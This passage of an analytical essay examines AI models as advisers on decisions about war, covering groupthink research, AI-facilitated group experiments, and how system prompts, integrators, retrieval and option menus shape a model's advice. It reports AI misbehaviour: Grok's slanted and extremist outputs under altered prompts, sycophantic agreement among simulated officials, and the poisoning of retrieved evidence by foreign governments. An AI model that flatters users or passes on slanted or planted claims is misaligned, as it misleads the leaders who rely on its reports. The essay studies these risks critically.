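According to Janis, Kennedy probably raised more sceptical questions than anyone else. But he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately, and did not ask whether others shared it. Kennedy, Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had very different assumptions about the plan, which never came out in the meetings.

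### How the theory has held up

Janis built his theory from disasters whose outcomes he knew, which makes symptoms easy to find. Esser reviewed eleven later laboratory studies that tried to test the theory more strictly, and found little support for the claim that cohesion causes groupthink. In several, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. The evidence about leaders was much more consistent. Groups with directive leaders generally shared fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions.

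In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the theory by coding public statements by the decision-makers in the historical cases. Those in Janis's groupthink cases spoke about the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more, as the theory predicts, but were no more hostile to their opponents. In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues compared historians' accounts of ten decisions with a profile of an ideal groupthink case. The results supported how Janis had classified his original cases, and linked groupthink to faults in organisation and procedure but hardly at all to cohesion. However, the historians knew how each decision had turned out, which may have influenced how they described the meetings.

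Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions in 1998, using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had not had. He concluded that the wish to keep the group cohesive mattered less than Janis had thought. Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and wanted above all to avoid losses and damage to their reputations. If Kramer is right, a better discussion in 1961 might have exposed the invasion plan's military flaws, but Kennedy might still have feared the political damage from cancelling it.

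A group can also make a poor decision without any pressure to agree. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) studied three biases that can push a government towards force. People take greater risks to avoid a loss, assume that an adversary intended the harm it caused, and think less of a proposal because the other side made it. Participants decided alone, in a group of equals, or in a group where advisers spoke and a leader chose. Neither kind of group reduced the biases significantly, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. Kertzer applied this to Ukraine in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), suggesting that group deliberation would be unlikely to make a leader less willing to take risks after a setback.

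These groups met in online chatrooms and lacked the loyalty of a president's inner circle, so the experiments do not test groupthink itself. They do undermine the assumption that consulting more people is a remedy. A later experiment by Carly Wayne and colleagues was more discouraging. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups in that experiment at first judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and then revised their view less when they received new information.

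### Groupthink, deference and sound agreement

When every adviser supports a strike, the minutes may not show why. The advisers may have stopped looking for reasons against the strike, which is groupthink. They may have doubts that they do not want to raise in front of the president, which is deference. Or they may have examined the evidence separately and found it convincing.

Schlesinger's memo shows that he had not talked himself into the plan, so his silence was deference. In 1989, the psychologist Clark McCauley similarly classed the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam as cases where group members agreed in public without being privately convinced. A 1985 laboratory study by Carrie Leana found that groups with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution, but their members privately agreed with it less.

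A better test for groupthink than a secret ballot is to ask each member separately how the plan could fail and what evidence would change their mind. People who have examined a plan can usually answer. If they can, and still agree, further dissent would mostly delay the decision. A secret ballot would expose deference but not groupthink, because members who have convinced themselves would vote the same way in private.

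### The case for an AI, and the worry about it

An AI adviser has no career to protect and no friends in the cabinet, so the pressures that silenced Schlesinger would not affect it in the same way. It can also list neglected options, as GPT-4 did when it proposed evacuation plans in the George Mason game. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) favours building a sceptical AI adviser for national security staffs, though it warns of "human-AI echo chambers" in which the two reinforce each other's biases.

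Another argument for AI is that it could save time and reduce the risk of leaks. Janis recommended that leaders bring in outside experts, set several groups to work on the same question and write alternative scenarios of the rival's intentions. He acknowledged that these measures could prolong debate and make leaks more likely. A model on a classified network could draft the scenarios in minutes, without anyone briefing another outsider.

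But Kennedy had already read Schlesinger's objections and heard Fulbright's, and he could have set aside a model's list just as easily. An AI might have been more useful for exposing the different assumptions held by Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara. If it had asked each of them to write down what the United States would do if the landing failed, and then shown all three the answers, they could hardly have gone on believing they agreed.

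A model may also be less independent than its lack of a career suggests. Training can make it sycophantic, and the imaginary officials that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played in the Taiwan Strait game agreed with one another far too readily. Zhu and colleagues reran Kertzer's experiments with GPT-4o playing the participants, and in five of six group comparisons the biases ran in the same direction as in the human groups. The model was using the participants' survey answers to imitate them, so this is weak evidence about the advice it would give in its own role. But when staff ask a model to simulate a cabinet's debate, it may reproduce the cabinet's biases.

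The opposite worry is that everyone converges on a trusted machine's answer. A minister who disagreed would then have to contradict both the model and the colleagues who had accepted its answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices more alike. The effect was larger when the model supplied more objective facts and smaller when it flattered or agreed with the user, so some of the convergence probably came from people learning the same facts. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people switched to the AI answer more often when several AIs agreed. That raised accuracy on some tasks, but it would make a mistake the AIs shared harder to resist.

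In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched such a convergence develop over 40 rounds. People and AI agents met in random pairs, described the same abstract shape, and then saw how similar their descriptions were. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they moved towards the humans' wording, and the group agreed more strongly than humans did alone. When they made up three-quarters, agreement was about as strong, but all the ideas in the final descriptions came from the agents. The humans at first resisted wording they took to be an AI's, then gradually adopted it as it became the norm. The game rewarded matching a partner and had no right answer, so it probably exaggerates how far ministers would yield in a decision about war.

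### What happened when groups deliberated with a model

Psychologists often use a "hidden profile" task to study how groups share information. They divide the facts among the members so that the group can identify the best option only by pooling what each person knows. Groups usually do badly because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already has.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 281 groups of five, who had to choose a city for a sporting event. In some groups GPT-4o acted as a facilitator, drawing out quiet members and keeping track of the pros and cons. It had no information about the cities. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61 per cent of the AI-assisted groups, compared with 39 per cent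 of those without a facilitator. But 23 per cent of the AI-assisted groups chose the best city, against 31 per cent of those without a facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance. If the AI-assisted groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen correctly.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. Their facilitator, GPT-5, did not know the candidates' ratings either. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when the group seemed to agree too early. With the facilitator, 56.5 per cent of groups agreed on the best candidate, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without it.

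The shared facilitator also led group members to reveal more of the privately held facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 out of a possible six, up from 1.7. The private facilitator produced no clear increase, though its groups spent less time repeating what everyone knew. Both versions increased messages of agreement by nearly 60 per cent. Agreement and decision quality both rose here, so a rise in consensus after an AI joins a discussion is not in itself a sign of groupthink.

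The two studies used different models and prompts, but the groups' starting positions may explain much of the difference in results. In the city task, everyone's facts favoured the same wrong answer, whereas in the hiring task each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had no shared favourite to give up. A war cabinet that already leans towards a strike is more like the city-task group, whose decision did not improve with the extra information.

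Neither experiment had a powerful leader. Lee, Hwang and colleagues came closer in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). They put three "seniors" in a chat with one "junior", whose assigned role favoured a different option, and let the seniors decide whether the junior would get a bonus. Across 24 groups, decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time.

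When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors' average rating of the overall experience rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 7. In another version, the junior could privately send an objection to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. This was meant to protect the junior, but the average rating fell to 2.9, and the juniors felt less safe about speaking than they had with no AI. They had watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. An official who passed an objection through a model could likewise avoid blame for it, but the objection could lose the influence it would have had under a name such as Fulbright's.

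Models did widen the discussion in groups without such a hierarchy. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), people discussing AI in healthcare expressed a wider range of arguments when a bot introduced ones they had missed, even when they knew it was a bot. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that people's own posts became less alike when an AI took part. Their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. But constant opposition may do harm. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), replacing one of three people with a contrarian AI lowered the quality of discussion on a creative task by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

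### When an AI would help

These results suggest that an AI is more likely to weaken groupthink if it asks members what they know before anyone offers a recommendation. The facilitator that improved decisions had no access to the right answer, so the group could not have improved just by adopting its choice. An AI that opens the meeting with a recommendation gives everyone something to agree with. The number of AIs probably matters too. A single AI in the meeting leaves most of the talking to people, but if every minister prepares with the same model, they may arrive with the same view and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

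In a computer simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral AI model shifted opinion more in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. That influence could help a cabinet whose members have all made the same mistake, if the model is right, but the cabinets that most need an outside view could also be the least able to resist bad advice.

The seniors in Lee's experiment trusted the AI too little to consider its objections. A cabinet that trusted it much more might consider them, but might also accept its recommendations too easily. A leader can reduce this problem by asking for the model's objections after the members have given their own views, and requiring someone to answer each one. If the leader instead begins by reading out the model's recommendation, it becomes the leader's favoured option. This is a form of directive leadership, which has the strongest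 support in the laboratory studies of any proposed cause of poor group discussion.

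## Who controls the question, the context and the options

Several people shape a model's recommendation before a leader reads it out to the cabinet, and the leader may never have met most of them. The cabinet still hears the recommendation as coming from the model alone.

Suppose a foreign coastguard has seized a country's supply ship, with 40 sailors on board, in waters that both countries claim. The president asks an aide whether to take the ship back by force, and the aide turns the question into a prompt. How the vendor trained the model affects how readily it recommends force or declines to discuss it. A system prompt from the vendor, and often another from the government, sets the model's role and limits. Integrators, the specialists who fit the model into the government's computer systems, have chosen which databases it can search and what form its answers take. Other officials have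 decided which cables and intelligence reports go into those databases. The model then writes perhaps four pages, and a staff member cuts them to one.

Any of these people could change the advice without writing anything false, but it would be easiest for the person who shortens the model's answer. If a paragraph on the third page gives a 40 per cent chance that some of the sailors would die in a rescue, cutting it could matter more than anything the vendor did.

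### The wording of the question

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts in different words changes what people choose. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), people imagined a disease that would kill 600 Americans and chose between two programmes. Of the 152 people in one group, 72 per cent preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain. The other 28 per cent preferred a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

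A second group of 155 read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Only 22 per cent chose the programme under which 400 people would certainly die. The other 78 per cent chose the gamble, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. All the programmes have the same expected toll of 400 deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by people's tendency to avoid risks when they stand to gain and to take them when they stand to lose. They saw the same reversal among university staff and doctors as well as students.

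The respondents faced no consequences and could not argue with anyone about the wording. But in Kertzer's experiments, group discussion did not significantly reduce the willingness to gamble to avoid a loss, so a cabinet may not be much safer than a president deciding alone.

Questions about war are rarely as neat as the disease problem, because their wording also selects the facts. The aide could ask the model about the ship in this way:

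"Their coastguard has seized one of our ships, the third this year. What military options would restore deterrence, and what would we lose by doing nothing?"

Or the aide could write:

"Their coastguard is holding 40 of our sailors, whose ship entered waters that both countries claim. How can we get them home safely, and how would the other side respond to a rescue by force?"

Everything in both prompts is true. The first leaves out the sailors, the disputed waters and the risk of retaliation, and it treats anything short of military action as doing nothing. The second leaves out the two earlier incidents, and so gives the model no reason to consider whether a quiet settlement would encourage a fourth incident. Both omit whether the captain crossed the line by mistake, which might give both governments an easy way to end the crisis.

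The wording of a question can influence the model and then the president, who reads an answer written in the same terms. Payne's earlier study found that models took more risks when a prompt described losses, and Gemini gave opposite answers in the South Korean dispute over who may attend cabinet meetings. Staff could put both versions of the ship question to the model. If the recommendation changed, the president would learn that it depended on the aide's wording.

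### What the vendor can change

Vendors disclose little about how they train their models, so the best evidence of their influence concerns system prompts. Much of it comes from several Grok incidents in 2025, which *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An engineer at xAI blamed an employee, and the company reversed the change. In May, after what xAI called an "unauthorized modification", Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline.

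These failures were so crude that users noticed them quickly. The New York Times looked for subtler changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on social questions such as abortion still leaned left, so the prompt had not overridden everything the model learned in training. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

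A vendor's views can also influence a model's answers without any instruction. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Its system prompt contained no instruction to do this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Willison attributed the search to training that linked Grok to xAI and xAI to its owner. He later found that xAI had added a line to its published prompts telling Grok not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. This is the most awkward of the incidents for a government, because officials could have checked every instruction and found nothing wrong.

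All this happened in a public chatbot, mostly on questions about American politics. A government's version may run under different instructions, and a vendor that deliberately slanted advice on war would risk losing a very large customer. But by xAI's account, the changes in February and May were not company policy, so a commercial interest in honest advice would not have prevented them. Anyone judging the answer Grok reportedly gave Trump on Venezuela would need to know which instructions were in force that day.

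Contracts determine who may adjust a government's model, and vendors have agreed to different terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) covers use on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other controls around the model, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google also has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to wording quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

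DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks by 1 May. Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of American citizens, but the Pentagon would accept no limits beyond those in American law.

Under OpenAI's terms, a filter update during a crisis could make a model refuse to answer a question it had answered the day before. Under Google's reported terms, officials could ask for the removal of a safeguard that hinders them, and the president might never learn of it. The dispute with Anthropic was about surveillance and weapons, so it did little to settle the rules for advice. The published part of OpenAI's contract bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval, but it does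 not bar the model from recommending war to the person who gives that approval.

### Integrators

Müller and colleagues argue that integrators get too little attention because people who investigate a failure usually blame either the design or the user. Integrators work between programmers, who often know little about international politics, and leaders, who often know little about software. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office appears to lead this work in the American military.

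Many of an integrator's choices look purely technical but can affect the model's advice. Suppose the navy's files are easy to connect to the model, while the foreign ministry's are on an older system that will take another five months to connect. If the ship is seized in the meantime, the model will have detailed plans for a raid and almost nothing on how the two countries settled earlier disputes. An answer template can similarly favor action if it has a box for the recommended action but none for reasons to wait.

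Integrators are also under pressure from the people they serve. Müller and colleagues cite an American military planning system from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer method. They also cite a proposal to adapt military AI to each decision-maker's objectives, preferences and susceptibility to bias. If a president tended to underestimate retaliation, such a system could stress that risk. But it could also learn to leave out whatever the president dislikes reading, and outsiders would see both as good service.

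An integrator who noticed this might not complain. Powerful users can overrule integrators or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, and Müller and colleagues warn that this imbalance encourages silence. Ordinary software testing offers little protection because it relies on showing two versions of a screen to thousands of customers and comparing the results, and a country has only one president. The article recommends compulsory training for integrators, organised discussions with the leaders they serve, and enough standing to raise problems openly.

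These proposals are sensible, but the argument for them is conceptual. Its historical cases concern aircraft carriers and codes, and it documents no case in which an integrator's choice changed a decision about using force. Such a case would be hard to find, because nobody notices integrators when they do their work well, and the answer does not show that a database was missing.

### The documents a model reads

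A model cannot read a ministry's whole archive for every question. Often, a search program divides the documents into passages, scores each passage by how closely it matches the question, and places the best matches in the model's context. If 200 passages bear on the seized ship and the program selects 20, the model answers from a tenth of the evidence.

The aide's wording helps determine which tenth. A prompt about "military options" will probably match contingency plans better than it matches old cables about fishing rights, even if the cables explain why the coastguard acted. So a slanted question can bring in slanted evidence, and the answer will then cite real documents that support the slant.

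If the model also searches the web, a foreign government could influence the evidence without breaking into any computer. It could publish the same claim in many articles, through outlets that appear unrelated. The claim might be that the captured sailors had confessed to spying, or that the coastguard had acted without orders. Some of the articles would turn up in search results, and some might enter the text that vendors use to train later models. A model that finds a claim on thirty sites may present it as well established, even though all thirty articles come from one source. A government could also use true claims in this way. To deter a rescue, for example, it could publish many accurate reports about its coastal missiles.

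Grok's behaviour in July 2025 is some evidence that a model can pick up a slant from what it reads. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes xAI's explanation that an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI did not blame a foreign state, and its own instruction was part of the cause, so the episode does not show that a foreign campaign would succeed against a government's system.

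Planted news stories are less likely to reach a model that searches only classified files, but an embassy cable that quotes one can still introduce its claim. Intelligence services have long dealt with planted stories. An analyst who reads thirty planted articles might notice that they appeared on the same morning and share a spelling mistake, but a president who reads only "widely reported" in a summary cannot see those signs.

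### The option menu

A leader usually chooses from an option menu, a short list of possible courses of action. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, described the best-known way of rigging one in a passage of his memoirs printed in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*. He wrote that a department forced to offer choices would put its favourite between "two absurd alternatives", so a president who knew nothing could satisfy every department by always picking Option Two.

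Kissinger was complaining about the departments while competing with them for control of what Nixon saw, which gave him a reason to make their lists of options sound worse than they were. Still, the tactic is easy to reproduce. In the ship crisis, a staff that wanted a raid could offer a diplomatic protest, a raid on the port where the ship is held, and the bombing of every naval base on the coast. The raid looks moderate next to the bombing, and a president comparing the three may not notice that talks through a neutral country are missing.

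Reports of the decision to kill Qassem Soleimani suggest that adding an extreme option to a leader's list can backfire. Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the foreign operations branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. After a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor on 27 December 2019, officials gave Trump a list of possible responses that included strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities and Iranian-backed militias. According to a New York Times report, which Firstpost reprinted as *Donald Trump opted for extreme measure of killing Iranian general*, the Pentagon added the killing of Soleimani mainly to make the other options seem reasonable. Trump first chose strikes on a militia. A few days later, after watching crowds attack the American embassy in Baghdad on television, he chose to kill Soleimani, and his senior officers were "flabbergasted". A drone killed Soleimani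 on 3 January 2020.

In NBC News's account, the option had a different origin (Lee, Kube and De Luce, 2020, *Trump authorized Soleimani's killing 7 months ago, with conditions*). According to the report, Trump had approved the idea in June 2019, provided that Iran's aggression killed an American and that he gave the final order. The option was therefore on the list because his condition about an American death had been met. Defense Secretary Mark Esper presented its pros and cons and made clear that he favoured it. Military leaders later showed Trump that killing Soleimani at Baghdad airport late at night would probably cause fewer casualties than the alternatives.

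Both reports rely on unnamed officials, and a spokeswoman for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said some of the characterisations given to the Times were false, without specifying which. Officials who feared a war with Iran had an obvious reason to say afterwards that they had never meant the option seriously. If they were telling the truth, the list influenced Trump in a way the officials who wrote it did not want. Nobody was using Soleimani as a decoy if NBC's sources were right. The list would have looked the same in either case, so a historian with only the list could not tell why the option was on it.

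The casualty comparison also framed the choice. If it counted only deaths in the strike itself, it left out anyone Iranian retaliation might kill, and it favored hitting a single car convoy over most military targets because fewer people would die in the strike.

Trump's behaviour six months earlier shows another limit to what a menu can do. According to Iran Times, which draws on Esper's memoir, Trump approved the most damaging of the strikes on offer against Iran in June 2019, then cancelled it hours later when he heard that it might kill up to 150 people. The casualty estimate influenced him more than the menu did, since he did not switch to a milder strike, as someone comparing the options might have done.

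In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* (2020), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, some former officials argued that staff should filter options more strictly, so that bad ones given little serious deliberation never reach the president. They had good reason to want more vetting, since a tiny group at Trump's Florida resort made the decision to kill Soleimani. But stricter filtering also gives more power to whoever decides which options are bad.

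A model could reduce that power by offering more options. In a minute, it can list twenty responses to the seizure of the ship, including some that no department would suggest because no department would carry them out, such as asking a neutral country to take custody of the vessel. But a long list can still omit the option that would get the sailors home, which may be a concession. The models in Payne's nuclear games never chose one.

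A model could also hide who wrote the options. In Kissinger's story, the departments' preferences were obvious because their alternatives were absurd. An aide could now ask a model for two alternatives that look serious but come out slightly worse than the raid, and the model could supply costs, timings and legal arguments for each. If the aide then presented the list as the AI's work, it would not be clear who was backing the raid. In NBC's account, Trump at least knew that Esper wanted Soleimani killed and could ask him why.

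The president could have a second official, who does not know which option the aide prefers, ask the model for a new list of options. The president should then ask about any option that appears on only one of the lists.

### Human aides have always framed advice

Human advisers can use most of these methods too, as a defender of AI advisers could point out. An aide can leave the disputed waters out of a handwritten note, Kissinger's Option Two predates chatbots, and Rusk kept other people's objections from Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs. The defender could add that an ambitious official may slant advice far more than a software company with no stake in the crisis. A manipulated model should therefore be compared with real staff, not with an imaginary neutral one.

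A president knows roughly what a defence secretary wants and can question or dismiss one who misleads. The president is unlikely to know the programmer who edits an AI adviser's system prompt, or even that anyone has edited it. Some influences on an AI's advice are not anyone's decision. Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions on Israel, apparently without anyone at xAI having told it to, so even an honest investigation would have found no one to question.

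One advantage of AI advice over human advice is that officials can run it again. Nobody can repeat the briefings of 1961 with a different aide, but the Times could put the same questions to Grok under each of its old prompts. Before acting, a government could ask the same question about the ship without giving the model the navy's raid plans, and see whether the recommendation changed. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, it would have to ask many times. If the model recommended a raid in 14 of 20 runs with the plans and in 5 of 20 without them, chance alone would produce so large a gap only about one time in a hundred. The president would then know that the advice depended heavily on whether the model had the plans.

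Such tests are possible only if someone has kept the material.

| Record | What it could reveal about the ship advice |
|---|---|
| The aide's prompt and earlier drafts | Whether the aide left out the sailors or asked only for military options |
| System prompts, model version and settings | Whether the vendor or a ministry changed something during the crisis |
| Passages the search found, with their sources | Whether the evidence came from one department or from a cluster of unfamiliar websites |
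| The full answer and the one-page version | What the staff cut |

A vendor's published prompts cannot replace this log. After Grok's failure in July 2025, xAI quoted an instruction that it said was partly the cause. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the company's published prompt history. He recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. A government would need the same arrangement inside its own network.

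*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on American government procurement by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, implements Trump's order against ideological bias in AI. It allows agencies to ask vendors for system prompts and for details of any changes that a reseller made or another government's rules required. They can also ask for features that show where an answer's information came from. But the memorandum only encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems, which are the ones most likely to advise on war, and it expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

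A full log would also be worth stealing, as any record of Trump's questions about Maduro would have been. Aides who expected an inquiry might keep their real questions out of it by asking them on a private phone.

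## Using AI analysis to justify a war already decided on

Legitimation means citing analysis to justify a decision that the analysis did not shape. Suppose a prime minister has privately decided to bomb a neighbour's missile sites. The prime minister then asks a model to assess the threat and reads the most alarming page to the cabinet as a reason for the strike, although it played no part in the decision.

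To the cabinet, using the model to justify a decision already made would look the same as two more honest uses. The model might have informed the decision by supplying a fact the prime minister did not know, such as how many missiles the neighbour had, whether or not that fact changed the decision. Or the prime minister might have meant to wait and been persuaded to strike by the model's argument.

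*The political functions of expert knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) draws similar distinctions for research in general. A government uses research instrumentally when the findings help it choose or adjust a policy. Research serves a legitimizing function when merely being seen to consult experts gives the government standing and a stronger claim to money and powers. It serves a substantiating function when it lends authority to one side's position in a political dispute. These labels are a little awkward here, because the prime minister with the alarming page is using research to substantiate rather than legitimize. The United Arab Emirates' AI cabinet member could serve the legitimizing function, since it makes the cabinet look modern even if no minister listens to it.

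Boswell developed the theory in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009) using evidence from European immigration policy. Extending it to war seems reasonable, because she expects governments to rely on research for authority where policy is contentious and risky.

A leader can honestly use AI analysis to justify a war already decided on. A government owes the public its reasons for a war, and a leader who decided on instinct may later find sound analysis that supports the decision. The justification becomes deceptive when the audience believes that the analysis produced the decision, or when the leader hides other analysis that supports the opposite conclusion.

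### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

The invasion of Iraq is the best-documented case of intelligence being used to justify a war already decided on. On 23 July 2002 Tony Blair met senior ministers, officials and officers in Downing Street. The minutes, taken by an aide, Matthew Rycroft, record a report from Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, who had just returned from Washington. Dearlove said that George W. Bush wanted to remove Saddam Hussein by force and to justify it by citing the combination of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, thought the case was thin because Saddam was not threatening his neighbours and Libya, North Korea and Iran all had greater weapons capabilities.

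The Sunday Times published these minutes, now known as the Downing Street memo, in May 2005. They are good evidence of what people around Blair believed but weaker evidence about Washington, because they contain one aide's summary of one visitor's impressions and because people still argue about whether "fixed" meant falsified or only arranged to fit. Five days after the meeting, Blair wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever", although the rest of the note set out the difficulties and what he thought a coalition would need.

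In March, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". When Blair presented a dossier on those weapons to the House of Commons on 24 September, he called the intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative". In his foreword, Blair claimed that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier included a claim that Iraq could use some of them within 45 minutes of an order, without explaining that this referred to battlefield munitions, not long-range missiles.

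In Washington, too, the conclusion came before the analysis. Vice President Dick Cheney declared in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies finished their formal estimate in October, and wrote it because senators had asked for it. In the classified version, the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but the public version left out much of the disagreement. On 31 January 2003, according to a note by Blair's adviser David Manning, Bush told Blair that he had pencilled in 10 March to start the campaign. Colin Powell presented the evidence to the UN Security Council five days later.

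Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence agencies' assessments of the Middle East when the United States invaded Iraq, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2006 that "intelligence was misused publicly to justify decisions already made". He recalled that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. Pillar had his profession's reputation to defend, but the timing is still evidence for his claim, since people who want analysis to guide them usually ask for it first.

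The British government overstated the case for invading Iraq by selecting evidence and dropping caveats, but the official inquiries did not find that it had lied. Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but judged that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence, that it would have made the intelligence seem firmer to readers than it was, and that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared in that form. Sir John Chilcot's much longer inquiry, which reported in 2016, concluded that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

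The intelligence on Iraq helped inform the decision to go to war as well as justify it, because Bush and Blair believed, as did most Western intelligence services, that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. But in 2009 the BBC asked Blair whether he would have gone ahead if he had known there were no such weapons. "I would still have thought it right to remove him," he replied, adding that he would have had to use different arguments. Blair was defending an old decision, so he had a motive to deny that it rested on a mistake. Taken at face value, though, his answer means that the intelligence he used to argue for the war was only part of his reason for it.

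Members of Parliament approved the war by 412 votes to 149 on 18 March 2003, and few of them had seen any intelligence beyond what the government chose to publish. The dossier Blair used to justify his choice also informed theirs, so its errors mattered to the vote even if they made no difference to him.

A leader's need for supporting analysis can also prevent a war. In December 2007 the American intelligence agencies published their judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that this "tied my hands on the military side", because he could not have explained an attack on the nuclear facilities of a country whose weapons programme his own agencies considered inactive. Agencies can restrain a president by withholding their endorsement. A chatbot that will draft the opposite assessment in a minute could weaken that restraint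 if the public accepts the chatbot's assessment in place of theirs.

### "I asked Gemini"

A domestic dispute in South Korea in October 2026 was something like a test of that. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, to attend cabinet meetings, although heads of investigative bodies customarily did not. Kim Ji-yong, the agency's first chief, attended on 20 October, and the opposition objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the president, the ruling party or government officials.

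The next day Lee posted Gemini's answers on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), the main answer was that the Government Organization Act contradicted the claim that the two chiefs should stay away, because the Act places both bodies under the president's authority.

Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini answered that attending could make the investigators look compromised. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won shared a similar answer and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Politicians soon also argued over Lee's corruption trials, which the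 courts had suspended when he took office. Jang Dong-hyeok, the People Power Party's leader, reported that Gemini's answer was that the trials should of course resume. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, asked why the country should not simply replace the president with Gemini.

The answers about attendance do not really contradict one another, because a law can put an agency under the president even if the agency's presence in cabinet damages trust in it. Lee had cited an answer about what the law allows, but the dispute was largely about whether attendance was wise. His opponents had asked about that question, which he left out.

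Lee and his office defended the post on Thursday. Lee said he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism defied basic logic and facts, not because he lacked the answer. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that the president "was not asking AI about how to govern" and had only checked facts about the law. The two defences are hard to reconcile, because checking a fact is an instrumental use, while citing AI to win an argument when one already has the answer is what Boswell means by substantiating a position. The timing supports Lee's version, as he had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January.

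The post brought Lee little visible benefit. Anyone with a phone could repeat his question or ask a better one, and within two days both sides could cite the model in their favor. If a government cited a classified model's assessment of an enemy, the opposition would find it much harder to respond this way, because it would have neither the model nor the documents the model was given.

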